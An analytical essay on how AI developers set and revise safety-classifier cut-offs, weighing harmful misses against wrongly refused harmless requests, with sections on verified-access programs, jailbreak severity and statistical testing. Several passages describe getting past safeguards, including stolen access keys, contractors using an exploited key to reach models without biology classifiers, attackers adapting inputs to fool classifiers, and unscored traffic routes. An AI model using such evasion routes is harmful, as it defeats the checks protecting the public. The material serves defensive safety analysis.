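OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. Anthropic had similarly started strictly with Fable 5.

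The safeguards varied with capability even within one model family. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna reached only the lower High level for cybersecurity and kept the safeguards designed for GPT-5.6. By November, OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

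GPT-6 Astra still uses a topic filter followed by a reasoning model. OpenAI also trained the main model to refuse more requests from accounts that look risky. For those accounts, the model refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally allow, which has much the same effect as lowering the classifier's cut-off.

### Better separation or a lower cut-off?

OpenAI publishes both error rates for its main models' own refusals in biology, measured without the classifiers:

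| Model | Unsafe answers to severe requests | Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests, which is what would happen if OpenAI had simply lowered a cut-off. GPT-5.6 Sol gave more unsafe answers than GPT-5.5 and refused fewer harmless requests. Astra seems to be better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, because unsafe answers to severe requests almost disappeared while refusals of harmless requests rose by only about one percentage point.

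An outside test of Astra with its safeguards on was less favorable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the bell-curve model, those results imply a separation of about 2.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.6 for Astra, while the cut-off fell from 2.3 to 1.7. So on this test OpenAI seems to have become stricter without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

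If the base rate stayed the same, the lower cut-off would make sense only if a miss had become about five times worse relative to a false positive. OpenAI rated both models High for biology, so the rating alone doesn't explain the change. In its other tests, SecureBio found some gains in biology, mainly on tasks that Astra carried out as an agent.

The two tests used different requests, and only SecureBio's included the safeguards around the model, so they don't show how much Astra's separation improved. Another SecureBio test shows why it helps to examine each layer separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes requests for help evading screening for dangerous biological orders. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused with the classifiers off, though every version refused with them on. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every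 request even without the classifiers. If SecureBio had tested only the complete system, it would have missed the early version's low refusal rate, leaving the classifiers as the only effective barrier.

### Google DeepMind's mitigation levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The first version, from May 2024, listed four levels of protection for released models:

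- Level 0 was ordinary industry practice.
- Level 1 added safety training, misuse filters and monitoring aimed at the dangerous capability.
- Level 2 required a target for how robust the safeguards had to be, and evidence from red-teaming that they met it before release.
- Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could use the capability at all, which Google DeepMind called an open problem.

Level 2 comes closest to a rule for setting cut-offs. The target was supposed to depend on the capability and how people would use the model, so a more dangerous model could require a lower miss rate. But the framework didn't specify how to calculate the target.

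In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced these numbered levels with a review of each model. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company writes a *safety case*, an argument that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, and a governance body must approve the safety case before general release. The September 2025 version of the framework defines its first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the expected harm a model adds by helping attackers with low or moderate resources. This is close to the sum of *H* over all harmful requests. The framework requires the added harm to be "severe" but doesn't quantify it, so a developer couldn't calculate a cut-off from the definition.

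Google DeepMind also sets *alert thresholds* below its critical levels to warn it that a model may be approaching one. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, reached the alert threshold for these weapons, and the company added safeguards as a precaution. It also reported that the model refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its model cards that year, the company gave the change in unjustified refusals from one model to another but not the rate itself, so readers couldn't tell how strict either model was.

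### Moonshot's alternative to a cut-off

A classifier can only block requests that pass through it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the classifier or retrain it to refuse less. The developer can't see how they use it, ban them or set a stricter threshold on their copies. Moonshot could still put a classifier on its own online service, but a blocked attacker could switch to a downloaded copy.

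Moonshot instead tried to make the model itself less useful to attackers, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The article reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

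Removing training material reduces *H* for every request, including those that no classifier would catch. It also helps developers that keep their models behind classifiers, because an attacker they block gets less help from switching to the open model. But Moonshot can't restore the missing skill only for legitimate users, so security professionals lose as much of it as attackers do. An attacker may also be able to restore some of it by giving the model the missing information or training it further.

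In the worked example, a classifier with a separation of 3 reduces the total loss per billion requests from $2 billion to $267 million. Removing training material would do as well without a classifier only if it cut *H* by about 87% and caused no loss to harmless users. The drop that The Next Web reports in Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score can't be converted directly into a change in *H*, but it gives little reason to expect a reduction that large.

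### How the three compare

| Developer | What leads to more protection | What it has reported | Is a cut-off tied to a stated estimate of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches, or may have reached, a capability level; an account looks risky | Recall for its monitors, precision in 2025, and both error rates for its models' own refusals | No |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches or approaches a critical capability level | In 2025, changes in unjustified refusals between models | No, though its capability levels refer to expected harm |
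| Moonshot | Concern about misuse of hacking skills, according to The Next Web | Hacking scores with and without the removed material, according to The Next Web | No, and it can't enforce a cut-off on downloaded copies |

OpenAI comes closest to publishing the numbers outsiders need to judge a cut-off. But its minimum of 95% recall applies to detecting biology content, not to stopping dangerous answers, and OpenAI didn't derive it from an estimate of harm. Its threat scenarios for Astra include a break-in to international financial systems that has multibillion-dollar consequences. That figure alone isn't enough to calculate *H*, and setting a cut-off would also require the base rate and *B*. OpenAI's framework instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves its safety advisers and leadership to judge what miss rate is acceptable.

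## Should every user face the same cut-off?

A virologist at a university hospital and someone who opened an anonymous account this morning can send the same question about a virus. A classifier given only the text scores both requests the same, but they aren't equally likely to be harmful. The best cut-off depends on the base rate of harmful requests, so a developer that can identify a group of users who rarely send them should give that group a cut-off that blocks fewer of its requests.

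In the example where harm is ten times higher, a developer with one cut-off for all users sets it at 0.73, blocks 23% of harmless requests and misses 1.2% of harmful ones. If the developer then checks some users' identities and employers and finds that harmful requests are a hundred times rarer in that group, at one in 100 million, the best cut-off for the group is 2.27. That cut-off blocks only 1.2% of the group's harmless requests but misses 23% of its harmful ones.

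The looser cut-off for verified users misses nearly a quarter of their harmful requests, but they send very few. A billion requests from verified users would include ten harmful ones, and about two would get through. A billion requests from users in general would include 1,000 harmful ones, and about 12 would get through even at the stricter cut-off.

In one sense the two groups still face the same standard, because the developer blocks any request with more than a one in ten million chance of being harmful. A verified user's request must get a higher classifier score before its chance of being harmful is that high.

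### Who gains and who loses

Suppose nine in ten harmless requests in some specialist subject come from people who would agree to be verified, while almost no attackers would. Once verified users have their own cut-off, harmful requests are about ten times more common among the remaining requests than before, so the best cut-off for unverified users falls to just below zero.

Per billion requests, the developer now blocks 62 million harmless requests instead of 232 million, and lets through about three harmful ones instead of 12. The total loss falls from about $700 million to $190 million. Both kinds of error become rarer because verification gives the developer information that isn't in the text of the request.

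But harmless users who don't verify are worse off, because the developer now blocks 51% of their requests instead of 23%. They send only a tenth of the harmless requests but receive more than four-fifths of the wrongful blocks. As more professionals join a program, the harmless people who can't join are treated worse.

### What weakens the case for a looser cut-off

A check makes harmful requests a hundred times rarer only if it admits harmless users at a hundred times the rate it admits attackers. For example, if half of all harmless security professionals enroll, at most one in 200 attackers can be allowed to enroll.

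A malicious expert may also do more harm each time the classifier misses a harmful request. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of a successful attack, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but raises an expert's chance by only a fifth, from 100 in 10,000 to 120 in 10,000. The model still adds 20 times as much risk when the expert uses it. The next table shows how this affects the cut-off for verified users.

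| Verified group | Score cut-off | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 100 times rarer | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% |
| Same, and each miss 10 times worse | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Same, and each miss 100 times worse | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |

In the last row, verification has no effect on the best cut-off. But professionals also lose more than other people when a developer blocks them. If *B* is ten times higher for them, that cancels a tenfold rise in *H*.

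Attackers can also steal or borrow a verified account. If thieves control one verified account in 10,000, and 1% of their requests are harmful, theft alone makes about one in a million of the verified group's requests harmful, the same base rate as for users in general. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys during break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A key with looser safeguards would have been more useful to them, so loosening the cut-off for verified users also gives attackers a reason to target those users.

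### Verified access for security work

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, as of October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming reported flaws | No default limit |
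| Red Team | Organizations only | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits, building attack tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Organizations only | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 |

The program mostly changes which activities the classifiers block, but it also adjusts how strict they are. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose. The classifiers may still wrongly block some work that a member's tier allows.

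Individuals applying for the Defense tier must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in two days. For the Red Team tier, it wants evidence of testing work, such as professional accreditation, public credit for finding a flaw, or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government.

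Several rules address theft and lending. Members of the Defense tier must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys from them on December 15, 2026. A seven-day limit would have cut the criminals' three weeks to one, unless they also stole the replacement key. Firms need separate approval before using their access to serve clients, and they can't yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the model. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, limits the approval to the uses the applicant described and warns that monitoring will continue.

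Verification is weaker inside an organization. Once an organization on Anthropic's Team plan qualifies for Defense access, all its users get that access, so the verified group includes users Anthropic may never have checked individually.

OpenAI runs a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber. The blogger George Liu, who enrolled in it, compares the two companies' programs in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. OpenAI widened its cybersecurity blocks for unvetted users in April 2026, so vetted users presumably kept access to some of the newly blocked work.

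### Verified access for biology

Anthropic took longer to open its strongest models to biologists. In June 2026 it planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said most biology and chemistry researchers would still have to use Opus models.

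Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program. Members get Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for professional research, and the model's other safeguards stay in place. Since November, researchers have been able to apply for the same kind of access to Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI has two routes for organizations that want fewer restrictions on its general models:

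- OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Its models give them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block help with weapons.
- OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from organizations whose research fits their institutional mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised education. Members must have controls against misuse by their own staff, report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a violation.

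A separate program gives organizations access to GPT-Rosalind, for frontier research that needs OpenAI's most capable biology models.

The companies have said little about how many people take part in these programs. In September Anthropic reported only that it had enrolled its first life-science participants, and OpenAI's two descriptions give no number. The limits of 75 and 25 users in the cybersecurity program apply to each organization, so they don't indicate the program's total size. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many harmless professionals the programs have helped.

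### Judging accounts without an application

A developer can also set different cut-offs for different accounts, based on what it knows about them. OpenAI in effect did this with GPT-6 Astra for accounts that looked risky.

Hiding one's location calls for the same calculation as verification, but it usually justifies a stricter cut-off instead of a looser one. Suppose half of attackers hide their location, compared with 5% of harmless users. The odds that a request is harmful are then ten times as high when the user's location is hidden. In the example with harm ten times higher, the developer should set a cut-off for these users that blocks 51% of their harmless requests instead of 23%.

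This approach catches people who would never apply to a verification program, but the harmless 5% may not know why the model keeps refusing them. Some of them may hide their location to protect themselves from a government or an abusive partner. A verification program at least tells users what evidence would get them better access.

### A framework for matching checks to risk

Verification is also useful for specialized biology models, such as those that design proteins or predict how a virus will behave. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes sorting these tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm. It recommends stricter checks for people who want to download a model than for people who use it through a developer's service.

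| Tool's risk level | Who may use it through a service | Who may download the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3: medium | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same users, if they have a reason to use it |
| 4: high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | The same users, if a specific project requires it |

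A level 1 tool might, for example, predict whether two proteins will interact. A level 4 tool might be trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data.

The developer first verifies a user's affiliation and either an email address or a phone number, to establish that the user is identifiable and legitimate. To accept a reason for access, it also confirms the person's identity, perhaps by video call, and looks for links to science such as publications. For a specific project, it also examines grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows about the work.

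The columns differ by one step because a developer keeps more control over a service than over a model people can download. The developer can monitor a service and withdraw access, but someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and share it.

The framework gives each tool a single risk level, which doesn't suit a general chatbot that answers questions about both school biology and dangerous pathogens. A chatbot developer could instead assign levels to subjects, so that users could ask about school biology without identification but would have to provide project documents to ask about dangerous pathogens. The developer would still need a classifier to decide each question's level. The framework also doesn't estimate how much each check lowers the base rate, so a developer can't use it to calculate a cut-off.

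### Working scientists and hidden purposes

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. The users had evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions on Claude, and several had hidden who they were or what they were working on.

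In one case, the classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they would do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists and banned the accounts behind it. The operator regained access within days and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

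Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept this work off the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. In a third case, someone used an account created with a random email address to resell access to more than a dozen customers. In about an hour, one customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

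The last two cases involved toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons. The classifiers mostly let the work through, as Anthropic intended, because they targeted help that would let novices make known weapons. One researcher told Claude to describe the toxin and viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that trusted-user programs are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology abilities. The cases support the first claim well but the second less well, because some of these scientists might have passed a check based on affiliation. They had institutions, projects and in some cases state funding, which are much of what Carter and Butchello look for in their strictest check.

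An honest applicant can also be wrong about what the work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A credential check would have confirmed that they were scientists, and if asked about their intentions, they would have given sincere, reassuring answers.

A developer therefore needs to know what the institution does and who controls the results, and to keep monitoring the work after approval. In the first case, the military connection was one reason Anthropic investigated further, even though the classifier had blocked the request.

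Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such work is. They also can't show how often vetted users misuse a model, because the people in them were evading Anthropic's controls. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Objections to verified access

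Anthropic limits individuals to the lowest cybersecurity tier, and OpenAI's biology programs accept only organizations. Independent researchers have good reason to complain that this gives a skilled person without an employer less access than a less skilled one with a job. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton defends verification by comparing it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. He argues that research on attack methods can't come from anonymous accounts.

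That justifies asking individuals for identification, which Anthropic already does, but not excluding those who provide it. A better reason to favor organizations is that they can supervise their staff, investigate misuse and pay for damage. Developers could let individuals provide some of these safeguards through a sponsor, such as a university or a software project that agrees to oversee the work. A strong public record of finding and reporting flaws should also count for more than a job title.

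Students have less of a record to show. OpenAI's approval of supervised education helps those at participating institutions, and a professor can vouch for a laboratory's members. Neither helps a teenager learning security at home, who still faces the stricter cut-off. Most beginners' questions can be answered without the riskiest material, so a classifier with a narrow scope would help beginners more than an easier application form.

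Foreign nationals can find it harder to get access. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only certain US organizations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working to expand access abroad. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favor established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted human reviewers, rather than automated checks, to assess unusual applicants.

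If developers argue that some countries' institutions present a higher risk, Anthropic's five biology cases can't show how much higher it is, because all five came from the company's own investigations, which included a search aimed at adversarial states. Applicants also can't change their nationality by behaving well. Evidence about a particular institution's work is fairer than nationality and probably a better guide to the risk, since even in that search most of the research was ordinary.

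Verification also reduces users' privacy, because they have to hand over identity documents and usually let the developer keep their conversations. Carter and Butchello report a concern that some scientists won't identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them targets of intimidation or funding cuts. A developer could reduce this risk by having an independent body check identities and pass on only the result, though somebody would still hold the records.

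Keeping no records has risks too. The platform in the first biology case used a service that retained no data, which hid its users' requests. Anthropic's planned compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would let organizations store conversations in cloud systems they control while automated checks look for misuse. By default, the customer's own staff would do any human review. That could catch a thief or a rogue employee, but it would offer much less protection if the organization itself is hiding what it does.

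## What should cause a cut-off to change after release?

The best cut-off depends on the base rate, the two losses *H* and *B*, and the separation. Any of these can change while the classifier stays the same, so a cut-off that is right at release can be wrong a month later. Five kinds of event should make a developer recalculate it.

| Event | What it changes | Which way the cut-off should move |
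|---|---|---|
| New evidence about capability | *H*, and often *B* | Down if the model helps attackers more than the developer thought, up if it helps them less |
| A jailbreak | Separation, for attackers who have it | Usually down, until the developer retrains the classifier |
| A changed baseline | *H* | Up if attackers gain better alternatives, down if they lose them |
| A better classifier | Separation, for everyone | Usually to a point that blocks fewer harmless requests |
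| A shift in users | The base rate | Down if attackers become a larger share, up if they become a smaller one |

Moving the cut-off is the wrong response if a jailbreak makes dangerous requests score just like harmless ones. Only retraining can fix this, because the classifier will block both kinds of request at the same rate wherever the cut-off is set. In the worked example, lowering the cut-off from 1.5 to 0.73 would raise that rate from 6.7% to 23%, so more than three-quarters of the attacker's requests would still get through.

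A shift in users is the hardest of the five to detect, because developers know only about the attackers they catch. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. All but one, a case of distillation, involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos. Fable 5's safeguards may have kept attackers away, or Anthropic may have missed those who got past them. Fable 5 was also available for less than three months of that period.

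### Why loosening needs more proof

Developers have good reason to demand more evidence before raising a cut-off than before lowering it. The fact that a miss is far worse than a false positive does not justify this asymmetry, because *H* already accounts for the greater harm. In the worked example, a developer adds $220 million to the total loss per billion requests whether it overestimates *H* tenfold and sets the cut-off too low or underestimates *H* tenfold and sets it too high.

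A better reason to wait for evidence is that developers take longer to notice when a classifier is too loose than when it is too strict. Fable 5's users complained about wrongly blocked requests within a day, but an attacker who gets a dangerous answer doesn't report it. If a model handles a billion requests a month, a classifier that is too strict costs $220 million if the developer notices after one month, while one that is too loose costs about $2.6 billion if the developer takes a year to notice. A developer also can't take back a dangerous answer, which makes waiting for evidence more valuable.

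But this habit can leave a classifier too strict, because evidence for tightening is much easier to get than evidence for loosening. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but no number of failed attacks can rule one out. Suppose that over two years, events justify lowering the cut-off by 0.77 four times and raising it by 0.77 four times, so the best cut-off ends where it started, at 1.5. If the developer makes every reduction but only half of the increases, the cut-off ends near zero, and the classifier blocks 51% of harmless requests instead of 6.7%.

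Mowshowitz argues that a company can't risk setting strict capability thresholds if it can never relax them, though he thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to relax them than they do now, especially when a release is pending. For classifier cut-offs, the evidence required should depend on what the change lets through. When Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August 2026, the change mostly let through school and health questions that the company had never considered dangerous. Such a change needs much less evidence than raising the cut-off for requests to write exploits.

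### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a developer sends a classifier *n* harmful test requests and the classifier catches them all. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. The developer can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 3/*n*, so the 0.67% limit in the earlier risk-budget example required about 450 test requests. Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AdvBench in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A perfect result on its 520 prompts shows only that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

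The rule assumes the tests are independent, but many test sets contain families of similar prompts written from one template. If the 450 requests came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be equivalent to about 237 independent requests under Kaur's correction. The developer could then show only that the miss rate was below roughly 1.3%.

Live traffic contains real attacks, but finding the ones the classifier missed is extremely slow. In the worked example, the classifier lets through 67 harmful requests along with 933 million harmless ones. A reviewer reading these at random would read about 14 million requests for each harmful one found. Reading only requests that scored just below the cut-off, between 1 and 1.5, would reduce that to about two million. Another AI model could read that many, but it would also miss some harmful requests.

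Attackers may also use approaches that a test set doesn't include, so a classifier could catch every test request and still miss all of theirs. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks. Researchers would need a large public collection of attack traffic to find out, and Kaur knows of none.

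### How many tests a decision needs

Kaur also calculates how the number of tests should depend on the stakes. *L* is the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. It differs from *H*/*B*, which compares two mistakes about a single request. A developer that starts with even odds that a model is unsafe should deploy it only if the tests reduce those odds by a factor of at least *L*.

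Suppose an unsafe model fails a share *p* of tests and an acceptable one fails half as many. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2), so the developer needs about 2 × ln(*L*)/*p* passes in a row. With *L* at 100, the developer needs 915 tests if *p* is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The number of tests depends much more on how rare failures are than on the exact cost ratio, since raising *L* to 10,000 only doubles it, while making failures ten times rarer multiplies it by about ten.

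A developer can use the same formula to decide whether to raise a cut-off, with *L* comparing an unsafe change with a needless delay. But requiring the new setting to catch all 915 requests would block nearly every change, because even a setting with an acceptable miss rate of 0.5% would have only about a 1% chance of doing so. A larger test that allows some misses is better. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two systems with failure rates of 1% and 0.5%.

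Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. Kaur counts a campaign in which each attempt builds on the last as one trial, however many prompts it includes. By that standard, the 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's newer classifiers amounted to far fewer than 198,000 independent trials. But suppose a campaign would beat a weak classifier 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that the classifier is weak by a factor of nine, and three separate failures reduce them by a factor of 729, which is more than enough when *L* is 100.

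This works only if the campaign is much less likely to beat an acceptable classifier than an unacceptable one. If it would beat an acceptable one 85% of the time, a failed campaign reduces the odds that the classifier is unacceptable by a factor of only 1.5. To interpret a failure, the developer needs to know how often the same kind of campaign succeeds against classifiers of known quality. It could find out by having some teams attack an old version with known weaknesses.

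### Attackers who adapt

Test results also go out of date because attackers respond to the classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. Jury designs a classifier. Contestant, who knows how it works, can change an input before it is scored, but each change has a cost. Jury wants to judge the original input correctly, so it should choose a classifier that allows for the changes Contestant will make. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal ways to do this for some types of cost. They also proved that, for costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

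Ignoring adaptation can make a classifier almost useless. In an experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a standard classifier was 81% accurate on inputs that hadn't been adapted to it, but only about 54% accurate on inputs that had, when guessing would have scored 50%. A classifier designed to anticipate adaptation was about 80% accurate.

In the worked example, if attackers learn to lower their requests' scores by 1, the share of harmful requests missed at a cut-off of 1.5 rises from 6.7% to 31%. The classifier would still catch 93% of the harmful requests in the original test set, so a developer that kept using that set would not notice the increase.

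Most attackers don't know exactly how a safety classifier works, so they have to learn by trying, which takes time and can get their accounts banned. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures safeguards by how much time attackers lose. In its example, a hypothetical developer asks testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many answers each tester gets for the hours spent. The developer adds time for accounts the testers would have lost, then combines the results with experts' estimates of how long novices would keep trying and how their chance of success grows with time.

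Suppose a novice needs 100 answers for a project and can use five a day. The project takes 20 days without safeguards, or 60 if getting past the safeguards adds 40 days. If two-thirds of the people willing to spend 20 days would give up before day 60, the safeguards stop about two-thirds of these projects, even though anyone who persists can get all 100 answers.

Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep working after release and be allowed to search for jailbreaks online or buy them, as attackers can. They also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Attacks take months in their model, so the risk exceeds the developer's ceiling only after three months. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time.

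Those figures depend on illustrative assumptions, and the argument doesn't work for attacks that take only days or a few requests. An agent that can carry out a whole project from one instruction could make such attacks more common. Clymer and colleagues respond to uncertainty with cautious estimates but warn that too much caution risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies.

### What the safety margin absorbs

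Some jailbreaks don't require a change to the cut-off. If the safety margin is wide enough, a jailbreak that makes requests look only somewhat more innocent unlocks borderline requests but not dangerous ones, and Anthropic classes it as minor. It treats narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behavior, as more serious, and universal jailbreaks as the most serious.

A developer that raises its cut-off can use up this protection without noticing. In the worked example, when the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 1, the share of ordinary harmful requests that the classifier misses rises from 0.6% to 2.3%. For attackers whose jailbreak lowers every score by 1.5, the share rises from 16% to 31%. A developer should test any higher cut-off on harmful requests both with and without known jailbreaks.

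The developer should usually respond to a narrow harmful jailbreak by retraining the classifier against that technique, because lowering the cut-off would affect every user and might not stop the jailbreak. A universal jailbreak can justify immediately lowering the cut-off or restricting access. Anthropic plans to use its severity scale to decide how urgently to respond, and says it will start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

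Anthropic didn't follow this reasoning strictly when it retrained Fable 5's classifier against a minor bypass reported by Amazon researchers. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of exploiting a flaw, so under the formula Anthropic had almost no reason to tighten. But Fable 5 was offline because of a US export-control order, and Anthropic was reviewing the bypass with the government, so it had more to consider than the harm from a miss.

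### Traffic the classifier never scores

A cut-off has no effect where the classifier doesn't run, as in the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor feedback platforms mentioned earlier. According to The Next Web, about 133 million exchanges took place there without biology classifiers. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so Anthropic's reviewers never received them.

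Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors' screening couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of just rating fixed answers.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high-risk, nearly all of them from the company's own teams or red-teaming. Staff read the rest and found a handful that might have been dual-use, but nothing clearly concerning. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is reassuring, but nobody knows how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

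In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which they could access without biology classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

Closing gaps like these can do more good than lowering the cut-off. Suppose 1% of harmful requests bypass the classifier entirely and it misses 0.67% of the rest, so about 1.7% get through. At a separation of 3, lowering the cut-off enough to reduce the classifier's miss rate tenfold would reduce the number that get through by about a third, but it would raise the share of harmless requests blocked from 30% to 58%. Closing the gap would reduce the number that get through by 60% and barely affect other users.

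Testing the classifier more thoroughly wouldn't have revealed either failure. Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would see a good chance that they had found a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak. A developer can look for such routes by training the classifier to block a particular harmless message, then sending that message through every product and platform each day. Wherever the message gets an answer, the classifier isn't working.

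The developer also needs a list of deliberate exemptions so it can tell them from mistakes. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards plan, for example, lets some vetted users use models without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

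### A routine for revising the cut-off

A developer could manage these changes by shadow testing them, introducing them in stages, logging the reasons and setting expiry dates. It should first write down what result would justify a change, so that it can't adjust the standard after seeing the data. Kaur recommends deciding in advance on the harm categories, the failure rates to detect and the decision rule.

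In *shadow testing*, the new version scores live traffic while the old version still decides what to block. This measures false positives well, because a random sample of 10,000 harmless requests is enough to estimate a 5% false-positive rate to within about half a percentage point. Staff should also read a sample of the requests on which the two versions disagree, to learn which subjects the change would newly allow.

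Shadow testing is much worse at measuring misses, so the developer should also run both versions on a private set of harmful requests that it never uses for training. If the classifier is trained on those requests, it may learn to catch them without getting better at catching other attacks. For the same reason, Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer limit training on its testers' prompts.

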